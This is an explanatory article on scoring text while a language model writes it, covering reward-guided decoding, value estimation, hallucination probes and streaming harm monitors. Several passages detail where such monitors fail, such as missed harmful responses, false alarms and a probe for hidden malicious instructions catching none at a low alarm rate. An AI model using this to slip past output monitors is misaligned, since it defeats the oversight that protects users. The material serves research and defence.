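# Scoring text while a language model writes it, and using the score to steer or stop the writing

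## How a text can be scored before it is finished

A language model writes text in order, one token after another, where a token is a word or part of a word. A second program can therefore give an unfinished answer a numerical score and use it to change how the answer continues or to end it there. Researchers have built such systems to keep output polite, on topic, formal in tone or free of invented facts.

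In an imaginary example, a user asks for a short biography of Lena Maas, a little-known Dutch chess player. The model has so far written "Lena Maas is a Dutch chess player, born in". Its training data held no dependable record of her birth year, but it may well give a year anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports a similar case in which three popular models answered a question about the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked machine-written biographies against Wikipedia in *FActScore* and found more errors for rarely mentioned people and towards the end of each text. For ChatGPT at the time, the share of supported facts fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer.

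### One token at a time

Before each token the model takes in the request and everything it has already written, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of a whole text:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, the output written so far. In a step called decoding, a rule picks one token from the distribution. The program appends that token, and the model runs again on the longer text until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the rules in use. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often with a temperature setting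 that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Beam search keeps several prefixes at a time, extends each one, and retains the most probable few.

The text so far can be read after every token, so scoring unfinished text requires only a program that runs between tokens. Whoever operates the model can also inspect its probabilities and internal activations at that point. Customers who use the model through a commercial interface often can't see the next-token probabilities, because providers increasingly withhold them, as Welleck and colleagues note. These customers can still score the visible text, but they have at best coarse ways to change the token probabilities, such as supplying a list of banned tokens.

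A model's own probabilities are a poor measure of quality. In machine translation, an exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty string. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (Koneru, Huck and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason probability is a weak measure. Probabilities must sum to one, so several equally good continuations split the total and each gets a low probability, though all of them could have high quality. Probability can also be high without good reason. Biographies very often give a year after "born in", so a year is probable in text about Lena Maas whether or not the model has any basis for the particular year it writes.

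### The score and what it stands for

An estimator is anything that gives the text a number, called a score, as a stand-in for its true quality. True quality is what someone wants from the text, which here is a biography that is correct and worth reading. Welleck and colleagues describe two substitutions between true quality and the score. Developers typically cannot measure users' sense of which outputs are acceptable, so they pick a reward function as a proxy for it. A learned scoring function then approximates that reward. Error can enter at both steps.

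Min and colleagues devised a very careful proxy for scoring biographies. Annotators split a text into short statements of one fact each and check every statement against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. The score is the percentage of statements that Wikipedia supports. It ignores omissions, as Min and colleagues acknowledge, so two safe sentences about Lena Maas can score higher than a detailed account of her career that contains one error.

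An estimator fast enough to run between tokens adds its own errors. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to estimate the probability that each token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, labelled the training data by looking up the names and dates on the web. A human checker agreed with those labels in 84% of 50 cases. On passages with planted errors, the labelling caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. A high probe score on Lena Maas's birth year therefore predicts that a fallible fact-checker would judge the year to be invented. The probe may also miss a sentence that credits her with somebody else's tournament win, since every name in it is real.

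In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) used a rule-based checker to test the metre, rhyme and sentence ending of the closing couplets of sonnets. Shakespeare's own lines passed 45% of the time and their system's lines 44%. Yang and Klein attribute the similar rates largely to the narrowness of the checker.

For qualities such as helpfulness, which can't be looked up in a reference work, the usual estimator is a reward model. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training adjusts the model until it tends to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. The common training objective, named after Bradley and Terry, sets the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ at $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Only differences between rewards matter, so a reward of 12 means nothing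 by itself. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, separates reward models that grade an output as a whole from process reward models, which grade each step of a solution. Both kinds are limited by the labels they are trained on. Raters who had no way to check a birth year, for example, may well have preferred a biography that confidently gave one to a biography that left it out.

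### Judging at the end or on the way

The simplest way to use an estimator does not change how the model writes. In best-of-n, a form of reranking, the model finishes n outputs, the estimator scores each, and the reader gets the one with the highest score. The advantages are that the estimator scores complete texts, which most estimators were trained on, and that there is time to look things up. But a reranker can only choose among the finished outputs, so if all eight biographies of Lena Maas contain an invented year, the chosen one will too.

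Koneru and colleagues show the same failure in translation. An English paragraph opened with "Department of Homeland Security", and all 25 of the top German candidates began with an error. Correct forms were among the five most probable tokens at the step where the error occurred, but they split the probability between them, so the wrong token ranked higher. The team therefore scored partial translations during the search. From English to German, ordinary beam search reached 86.93 on an automatic quality metric. Reranking 25 finished candidates with the team's estimator raised that to 87.40, and using the same estimator during the search raised it to 88.95. Scoring during the search beat reranking with a leading off-the-shelf estimator by 1.16 points when the system translated whole paragraphs and by 0.38 when it translated sentence by sentence, which fits the idea that long texts offer more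 chances to go wrong early. The metric is itself a learned estimator, so these scores are not human judgments.

Waiting to score finished text also delays the reader. With best-of-n, a reader sees nothing until all n outputs are complete, which Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, consider intolerable for something as long as an essay. Thorough fact-checking takes even longer, so it is practical in an evaluation but far too slow to run between tokens. According to Obeso and colleagues, one sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls.

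### What a running score can do

Back at "born in", a developer with a running score can change the odds of the next token. Yang and Klein multiply the base model's probability for each candidate token by an estimated probability that the finished text will have the desired property, and then rescale. (The base model is the language model before any steering.) In symbols, with $a$ for the property and $x_{1:i}$ for the text up to and including the candidate token $x_i$:

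$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{1:i})\, P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

Let the property be "contains no invented facts", and suppose that only three tokens are in the running. The numbers below are made up.

| Next token | Base model's probability | Estimated chance of a sound biography | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20", the start of a year | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
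| "Rotterdam" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| "the", as in "the Netherlands" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

A year is still the most likely continuation, but it is no longer more likely than not. The text contains nothing false yet, so the estimator has to predict how good the finished text will be after each possible continuation.

Steering of this kind moves the model away from its ordinary behaviour, and KL divergence measures how far. For a single token it compares the steered distribution $\pi$ with the base model's distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over all candidates $z$:

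$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_z \pi(z) \log \frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the steered model favours tokens that the base model would rarely pick. For the table above it is about 0.18. Developers try to keep it low because, as Mudgal and colleagues warn, a model that strays far from its base distribution tends to get worse at other things. A score also stops tracking true quality when a model is optimised too hard for it, which is called over-optimisation. Many methods therefore maximise the expected reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence, and the multiple sets how much drift is acceptable for a given gain in reward.

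A developer can also have the model write several short continuations and compare them, rather than adjusting single tokens. Mudgal and colleagues sample K continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keep the one with the highest score, and repeat from there. For Lena Maas, the candidates might be "born in 2002 in Utrecht", "born in 1998", "born in Rotterdam to a family of teachers" and "born in the Netherlands, who plays in the national league". If the estimator works, the last one is chosen and the biography continues without a date. Two of the candidates already contain a full year, so the estimator can score an actual date, whereas the token-by-token method had to predict what would follow. The reader waits for one short block at a time, and in their experiments this method matched the reward of best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates. Wu also describes a hybrid that starts many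 full outputs in parallel, scores them with the reward model as they grow, and abandons the unpromising ones early.

Stopping the writing requires only a score threshold, not an alternative continuation. Obeso and colleagues tested this on short factual questions. Their system halted as soon as any token's score passed the threshold and gave an answer such as "I don't know". In the biography, the halt would come slightly late. Their paper gives the example "born in 2002", where only the last token, "02", may be wrong, so a well-trained probe gives its high score there. By then the year is complete, and if the text is streaming to a reader, it may already be on the screen. The system may also miss an error or halt when there is none. On long texts, their best probes caught about 70% of invented items and wrongly flagged 10% of correct ones. At that setting, a biography with ten genuine names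 and dates would cause one false alarm on average.

### Where the methods came from

Scoring text before it is finished comes partly from machine translation, where quality estimation means predicting how good a translation is without a reference translation to compare it with. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) used such predictions, among other methods, to rerank finished candidates, and beat the usual search for the most probable output on both automatic metrics and human assessments. *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023) built the estimator into the translation model itself. Earlier work on controlling style and topic had already scored unfinished text. For FUDGE, Yang and Klein labelled every prefix of a training text with the property of the finished text, so their classifier learned to predict that property from a partial text. In one couplet, the system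 had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable, and after seven syllables it wrote "pretty" before "clear" so that the rhyme fell in the right place. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, used a small reward model that processes only the newest token at each step and reuses its earlier computations, which added about 3% to the computation needed to run a language model with 65 billion parameters. In the same year, Mudgal and colleagues connected token-level steering to the theory of reinforcement learning. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, then used human-preference rewards during decoding as a substitute for reinforcement-learning training. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still uses ARGS as a baseline, alongside best-of-n.

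## Deciding what the score of an unfinished text should mean

A developer may want to know two things about an unfinished answer. The first is how good the text is so far, meaning whether the sentences already written are correct, clear and harmless. The second is the value of the prefix, which is the expected quality of the finished answer if the base model continues from this point. The two often agree, but one can be high when the other is low.

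Suppose a user asks for a proof that a whole number $n$ is even whenever $n^2$ is even, and the model has written two openings. The first is "OK so say n isn't even, then it's odd, so like 2k + 1, and squaring that you get 4k² + 4k + 1, which". The second is "Let n² be even, so that n² = 2k for some integer k. Taking square roots, we obtain". The first is clumsy, but it is one line away from a correct proof, because $4k^2 + 4k + 1$ is odd, so an odd $n$ cannot have an even square. The second reads like a textbook and contains nothing false, but the square root of $2k$ doesn't show whether $n$ is even, and the model may well go on to assert that it is without proof. Someone marking the two fragments would probably prefer the second, but an estimator of value should score the first much higher.

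Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, describe the same split among process reward models. Some developers train them to detect errors in the latest step, and others to estimate whether the solution can still come out right. If a model makes an arithmetic slip that it nearly always corrects two lines later, an error detector should score that step low and a value estimator should score it high. Value is the natural target for choosing between two continuations when the reader will see only the finished answer. When the text streams to the reader as the model writes, the quality of the text so far also matters, because a dangerous instruction can do harm as soon as it appears, whatever follows it.

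### Value as an average over continuations

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, write out the definition of value that Mudgal and colleagues use in Controlled Decoding:

$$V(x, y_{1:i}) = \sum_{y_{i+1:|y|}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1:|y|} \mid x, y_{1:i})\, r(x, y)$$

The sum runs over every way the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ could finish the text after its first $i$ tokens, and weights the reward $r$ of each finished text by the probability of that ending. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is the probability that the answer will be correct. The definition also implies that the value of a prefix equals the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities for that token.

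Rashid and colleagues object that this score depends on the base model, which the developer is trying to improve. In their example, the base model continues one prefix to the best possible answer, with a reward of 6, half the time and to an answer with a reward of −6 the other half, so the prefix scores 0. Another prefix always leads to an answer with a reward of 4, so it scores higher, even though the best answer starts with the first prefix. They propose scoring a prefix by its best continuation instead, and they train for this by requiring its score to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions.

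The better definition depends on how the rest of the text will be written. If the base model continues unaided, the first opening ends badly half the time, and the average is the right guide. If an estimator will steer every later token, it may avoid the bad ending, and the average over unsteered continuations is too pessimistic. But scoring by the best continuation may barely separate a promising opening from a hopeless one, because almost any prefix has some excellent continuation, even if it is only one that begins "That was wrong, so here is a correct proof". The average is also practical, because a developer can measure it by letting the model write.

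### Estimating value with rollouts

A rollout is a completion sampled from a prefix to see how it turns out. Suppose the model completes one of the proofs 20 times and a checker finds 7 of the completions correct. The estimated value is 7/20, or 0.35. Another 20 rollouts might give 5 or 10 correct ones, and the standard error measures this variation:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

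If 7 of 20 completions from a prefix are correct, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.18 to 0.57, so a prefix with 9 correct out of 20 is not reliably better. Halving the standard error takes four times as many completions. More completions don't correct the checker's mistakes. A checker that checks only the final answer counts a right answer reached by bad reasoning as a success.

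Scoring one answer at ten points with 20 rollouts each would take 200 completions, which is too slow for most live uses, so rollouts mainly supply training labels for a faster estimator. The dataset that Li, Huang and colleagues use records how many of 16 rollouts from each prefix succeeded. Developers commonly train on the ratio, which treats 6 successes out of 16 as a value of exactly 0.375. The team's own model, BetaPRM, instead outputs an expected success probability $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which is higher when the estimate of $\mu$ is more certain. These define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value from 0 to 1 is. Training raises the probability of the observed count, such as 6 out of 16, under that distribution.

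The standard deviation of the belief is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)}$. With $\mu = 0.35$, a concentration of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.21 and a concentration of 40 gives 0.07, so a developer should trust the same score more for a prefix with a higher concentration. When used to pick the best of 16 solutions to mostly visual mathematics problems, BetaPRM beat a model trained on the ratios by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying network. Its selection rule also subtracted a penalty for uncertain steps, so some of the gain may come from that rule rather than from better estimates of value.

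### Why a reward model for finished texts misreads prefixes

ARGS (Khanov and colleagues) scores partial text at every token with a reward model trained only on finished answers. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this training guarantees nothing about the scores of partial text. The Bradley-Terry loss includes only finished answers, so two models that give those the same scores have the same loss, however they score partial text. In the paper's extreme example, a model gives all partial text a score of zero and the whole reward at the last token. Its training loss could be perfect, but steering with it would not change the base model's choices until the final token.

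The theorem describes what the training allows, but a real network is unlikely to score prefixes at random. More likely, it scores a prefix as if it were a short finished answer. The opening of a careful proof may then score below a brief answer that is complete but wrong, because the proof's conclusion is missing.

A partial text can also score lower just because of where it is cut off. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, steer the captions a model writes for images. They warn that a reward model may give a lower score to the more accurate of two partial captions because it breaks off mid-word. In the biography of Lena Maas, "born in Rot" might score below "born in 1998" only because "Rotterdam" is incomplete. The team therefore scores captions at the ends of sentences. They give this effect as a reason for their design but don't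 measure it.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured the overall mismatch for harmful content by training a 7-billion-parameter classifier on finished responses and then running it on responses as they grew. Their main measure, macro F1, which combines missed and false detections and averages the result over harmful and harmless responses, fell from 92.75 to 78.60. The classifier still caught 98% of the harmful responses, but it also flagged 37% of the harmless ones. Some of these false alarms may come from judging the same response hundreds of times, since each judgment is another chance for error.

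Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) test the scores more directly in *From Outcomes to Processes*. They took pairs of answers from a preference dataset, cut both to the same length, and counted how often a reward model scored the opening of the preferred answer higher. The rate was 57% at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where guessing would give 50%. They treat 100% as the ideal, which they call score consistency, and regard the shortfall as a fault in the reward models.

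That is too strict. Five tokens usually reveal little about which answer will be better. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which stood in for human judges in the same study, favoured the opening of the eventual winner less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. Full consistency is also sometimes possible only if openings tie. In the example with rewards of 6, 4 and −6, the first opening would have to score at least as high as its rival because 6 beats 4, and no higher because 4 beats −6. The low percentages therefore reflect both the reward model's errors and real uncertainty about how a text will end.

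### Training on every prefix

The simplest remedy is to put every prefix into the training loss, as Yang and Klein did for FUDGE. For a text of $l$ tokens with a rating $\hat r$ between 0 and 1, Deng and Raffel minimise

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

where $r_t$ is their reward model's prediction of that rating after $t$ tokens. The factor $t$ gives longer prefixes more weight. In a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so a wrong guess after the first token costs a quarter as much as the same error at the end. In one passage of their 2024 paper, Rashid and colleagues group this method with ARGS as one that learns from full texts only, but every prefix appears in its loss, so their theorem does not apply to it.

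The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average rating of the texts that begin with a given prefix. The trained model therefore approximates a value, but it averages over the continuations in its training data, which may differ from the base model's. To reduce toxic language, Deng and Raffel trained such a model on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity. If commenters usually finished a certain phrase with an insult, the phrase gets a bad score even if the base model would nearly always finish it politely.

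Rashid and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to preference data. They compare the openings of two answers at each length and label the opening of the preferred answer as the better one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two openings' scores then determines the probability that the first leads to the preferred answer. On summaries of Reddit posts, steering with this model reached an average reward of 2.36, as judged by a separate reward model, against 1.57 for ARGS, with standard errors of about 0.2. On dialogue, the averages were −0.88 and −0.97, a difference well within the error.

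Inherited labels have a weakness that the same group described a year later. Rashid and colleagues construct a dataset of three comparisons in which the best answer wins once and two bad answers that share its opening each lose once. The shared opening has one win and two losses, so it scores below the opening of a worse answer. An opening's score therefore depends on how often it appears among winners and losers, as well as on how good its continuations can be.

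### Regression on rollouts

Controlled Decoding trains its estimator on the base model's own continuations. The base model completes a prefix, a reward model scores the completed answer, and training moves the estimator's score for the prefix towards that reward. The loss is again a squared error, so the estimator learns an average, this time the average reward over the base model's continuations, which is how value is defined. The reward model scores only complete answers, as it was trained to do. One continuation per prefix can be enough if the training set is large, because the noise averages out over similar prefixes.

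The drawback, as Rashid and colleagues point out, is that each new base model requires new rollouts and a retrained estimator. Choosing the right target also doesn't guarantee good results. In their test on Reddit summaries, Controlled Decoding reached an average reward of only 0.32, far below ARGS, whose prefix scores have no theoretical backing. Rashid and colleagues have a competing method, but their test suggests that errors in estimating the value can matter more than the choice of target.

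### Labels on single tokens

Labels can also mark where in a text something is wrong. Li, Sheng and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses in which every token is labelled as harmful or harmless. A language model split each response into sentences and labelled each sentence, and the team kept only responses whose sentence labels were consistent with the label of the whole response. In the harmful sentences, a program then labelled content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful, but not function words, such as prepositions. Even in harmful responses to harmful prompts, only 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words were labelled harmful.

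Such labels describe the text so far. To add information about the ending, the team trained its Streaming Content Monitor with two kinds of supervision. One part of the network, the token scorer, learns the label of each token from the text up to that point. Another part, the holistic scorer, reads the network's state at the last token and learns whether the whole response is harmful. Both use the same underlying network, so training for the second task also shapes what the first can draw on. A third loss term pushes the two to agree. If $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the predicted probability that the response is harmful and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest score of any token, the term is

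$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\left(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}\right)$$

With $c_{\text{hol}} = 0.9$ and $c_{\text{tok}} = 0.2$, the network rates the response as harmful overall but rates no token in it as harmful, and the loss is 1.27. Raising $c_{\text{tok}}$ to 0.95 cuts the loss to 0.05. After training, the team discards the holistic scorer, and the monitor stops a response once the token scorer has flagged a set number of tokens.

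The table gives macro F1 on FineHarm's test responses. The first two columns of results use a classifier trained on finished responses.

| Parameters | Classifier on finished text | Same classifier on growing text | Streaming Content Monitor on growing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a response. Both additions helped. The 7-billion-parameter version fell to 90.78 without the holistic scorer and to 96.13 without the agreement term. The detailed labels helped less than one might expect. When the team copied the label of the whole response onto each of its tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter version still reached 95.38, against 97.91 with the labels on content words.

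These scores probably overstate how well the monitor works. Dropping responses with inconsistent labels removed about a third of the original collection, and the test responses come from the remainder, so the test excludes many of the hard cases. On ToxicChat, a separate collection of conversations with chatbots, the 7-billion version scored 70.08. It caught 43% of the harmful responses, and more than half of its alarms were false. It still did better than two older classifiers of toxic language on the same test.

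A token's score is also harder to interpret than with the other two remedies. The monitor responded to the word "However" in a response that first condemned poaching and then gave instructions for it. The word itself is harmless, so the network had evidently learned something about what tends to follow it. A score of 0.7 therefore combines harm already in the text with predicted harm, and a developer should not read it as a 70% chance that the finished response will be harmful.

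### Checks for a builder

An estimator of value can be tested using only a log of finished outputs from the unsteered base model and a trusted judgement of each. The test needs no extra sampling because every finished output is a rollout from each of its own prefixes.

Scores are calibrated if they match later outcomes. To check this, a builder can take 200 outputs that scored about 0.35 at token 50. About 70 should turn out correct, though chance could explain any number from 57 to 83. The builder should repeat the check at tokens 100, 200 and 400, because pooling all positions can hide scores that are too low early on and too high later. The average score over the whole log should also stay level across positions, with outputs that have already ended counted at their final quality. If the average rises as the texts grow, the estimator is probably scoring texts too low because they are unfinished.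 Scores from reward models without a fixed scale need to be converted before these checks. The builder can fit a separate conversion for each position, using other outputs.

A similar test can measure the effect of form that Mañas and colleagues describe. The builder scores a text just before and just after an almost certain token, such as "dam" after "Rotter". That token adds almost no information, so the value should hardly change, and a jump in the score must come from the form of the text.

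Many uses of a score need only a good ranking. A common measure of this is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports it for an ordinary reward model on responses to 50 prompts. Tau between the scores of partial responses and their final scores rose from 0.42 after the first block of tokens to 0.84 after the third. If there are no ties, 71% of pairs were in the right order after the first block and 92% after the third.

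These figures look much better than the 57% to 60% that Xie and colleagues found, but they come from an easier test. The same reward model gave the final score, so an error it makes on both the prefix and the finished text counts as agreement. Comparing texts across prompts also raises the agreement, because some prompts get low scores however the model answers. For steering, the builder should compare several prefixes of the same length for the same prompt, and should judge the finished texts without using that reward model.

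Even a perfect estimator would get some pairs wrong. Suppose two prefixes have true values of 0.35 and 0.55, and the model finishes each once. Only the better prefix succeeds 36% of the time, and only the worse one 16% of the time. The rest are ties, so a perfect estimator picks the winner in 69% of the pairs that have one. Rollouts from a sample of prefixes can show this limit for a real task. An estimator that ranks 60% of pairs correctly may be poor on one task and close to the limit on another.

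## Choosing what produces the score, and at what cost

The compute that estimators need varies by many orders of magnitude. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a base model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations for every token of a biography. The table compares four kinds of estimator with that figure. Its numbers are rough and assume that the estimator processes each token once. A scorer that reprocesses the whole text at every check needs far more compute.

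| Estimator | Reads | Added computation | Added delay | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | The next-token distribution | Almost none | None | Errors the model makes with confidence |
| Linear probe | Activations at one layer | About one ten-millionth | Almost none | Kinds of error absent from its training labels |
| Process reward model or other scorer with 7 billion parameters | The text | About 10% | One pass of the scorer per check | Errors in subjects outside its training data |
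| Language model with 70 billion parameters as judge | The text and written instructions | At least 100% | The time it takes to write a verdict | Errors about facts the judge does not know |

### The model's own probabilities

The base model computes a probability for every candidate token anyway, and an estimator can use that distribution as it stands. One signal is the probability of the token the model chose, with a low value as the warning. Another is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the candidates $v$:

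$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

In the biography of Lena Maas, the three candidates after "born in" had probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, which gives an entropy of 0.80. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give 0.11.

Researchers usually compare such signals by AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms. This is the probability that a randomly chosen invented item scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open Meta model, Obeso and colleagues scored each name, date or citation by its most suspicious token. Both signals reached an AUC of only 0.71.

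Entropy is high wherever several good continuations share the probability, as they do after "born in". It is also less useful once an error has begun. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites a finding by Snel and Oh that entropy identified the first token of an invented passage with an AUC near 0.8 but was close to chance on the tokens after it. A model can also be wrong without any sign of doubt. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of numerical answers to financial questions, probes were most useful among the confident answers, where the output probabilities revealed little.

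These signals work better on short questions, because a spread of probability is less likely to have a harmless cause when a question has only one right answer. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, entropy scored 0.94 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, slightly above a linear probe's 0.92. The test excluded borderline cases by keeping only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

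Semantic entropy measures how much continuations differ in meaning, rather than in their tokens. In the version for long answers, the model returns to the point just before a name or date and writes ten continuations. GPT-4.1 compares them in pairs and groups those that imply each other. Suppose four continuations give Lena Maas's birth year as 1998, three as 2002, two as 1995 and one as 1989. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their entropy is 1.28. If all ten give the same year, the entropy is 0, even if that year is wrong.

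This method needs ten short continuations and up to 45 comparisons for each name or date. On the long answers, it reached an AUC of 0.71, no better than ordinary entropy. One likely reason is that it counts continuations naming a year, a city and a country as different meanings, although they don't contradict each other. A live system would also have to recognise when a name or date was about to begin, which the labels marked in the test.

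### Probes on activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes at each of its layers on the way to the next token. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe takes the activations $h_i$ at token $i$, from a layer 95% of the way through the model, and computes

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

Here $w$ holds one weight per activation, $b$ is a constant, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability that the token belongs to an invented item. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, so the base model writes exactly as before.

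In principle, activations hold no information that the text lacks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proves this by noting that a fixed model computes its activations from the text so far, so any rule based on activations is also a rule based on that text. Using activations still has a practical advantage, because the base model has already retrieved whatever it can about Lena Maas. A small text classifier would have to do that work itself with far less knowledge.

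The web-search labels contain errors, and the label "invented" also covers items for which the search found too little evidence to decide. A correct birth year for an obscure person can therefore be labeled invented if it appears nowhere online.

The label "invented" covers all of "born in 2002", so ordinary training also pushes up the scores of "born" and "in". The loss therefore has a second term that depends only on the highest score in each phrase:

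$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i c_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is $-\log p$ for an invented item and $-\log(1-p)$ for a genuine one. The labels are $y_i$ for a token and $y_s$ for a phrase $s$. The factor $c_i$ is 10 inside labelled phrases and 1 elsewhere, which keeps the many ordinary words from dominating.

Suppose the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the year is invented. The token-by-token losses add up to 6.32 before weighting, and almost all of that comes from the first three tokens. The phrase loss is only 0.11 because it depends only on the highest score. If the year were genuine, that score would be a false alarm and the phrase loss would be 2.30. During training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later from the highest-scoring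 token in each phrase. Koneru and colleagues handled the same problem in translation by ignoring every token of a wrong phrase except the last.

A stronger version of the probe also trains low-rank adapters, small additions to the weights of the layers below it. The adapters change how the base model writes. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters without any safeguard cut the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. With a strong penalty on KL divergence from the original model, the score was 71.2%. The penalty reduced the AUC for detection only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.890, which was still above the linear probe's 0.854.

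The next table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Signal | AUC, long answers | Invented items caught at a 10% false positive rate, long answers | AUC, trivia | AUC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen token | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
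| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes did well on mathematics although their training labels covered facts such as names and dates, so they seem to detect a more general sign of error. But the figures for long answers overstate how well a live monitor would perform, because the test scored only the labelled items and never counted a high score on an ordinary word as a false alarm.

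Training examples have to resemble the text that the probe will monitor. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 AUC lower than probes trained on long answers, and adding more trivia examples did not close the gap. On trivia, probes trained on long answers trailed those trained on trivia by less than 0.05. Trivia labels are much cheaper, but monitoring biographies requires labelled text of that length and density.

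A high AUC also doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, because it averages over every threshold, including those that would stop too many good outputs. Gao tested a probe for whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in its data. The probe's AUC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 cases. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested probes for errors in tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software. When set to catch 90% of the errors, probes on 70-billion-parameter models also flagged about 34% of the correct calls on average, and probes on models with about 8 billion parameters flagged 50% to 60%.

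*GateWatch* (2026) points out that one probe adds almost no overhead to a running service, but the weights of many probes add up. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examined the rounding differences that come from batch size and numerical precision. These differences changed fewer than one in a thousand verdicts on a prompt, but while the model was writing, they sometimes changed the tokens it chose, so the probe judged a different text. An engineer who reruns a halted answer may therefore not see the same alarm.

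### What the scores buy in practice

Obeso and colleagues tested halting on questions from SimpleQA, replacing an answer with "I don't know" if any of its tokens scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%.

Multiplying these rates shows that, out of 100 questions, the number of wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 and the number of right answers fell from about 21 to 10. By the same calculation, the four other models in the test lost 46% to 71% of their right answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that a meaningful cut in errors means losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for users who expect help as well as accuracy.

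Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and how often the model is right without halting. Here the system gave up 12 right answers to avoid 45 wrong ones. If "I don't know" counts as neutral, halting is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. If the model had been right on 90 of the 100 questions and the probe had stopped the same proportions of right and wrong answers, the system would have given up 49 right answers to avoid 8 wrong ones. Halting would then be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than about six times as much harm as a right answer does good.

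### Process reward models and other separate scorers

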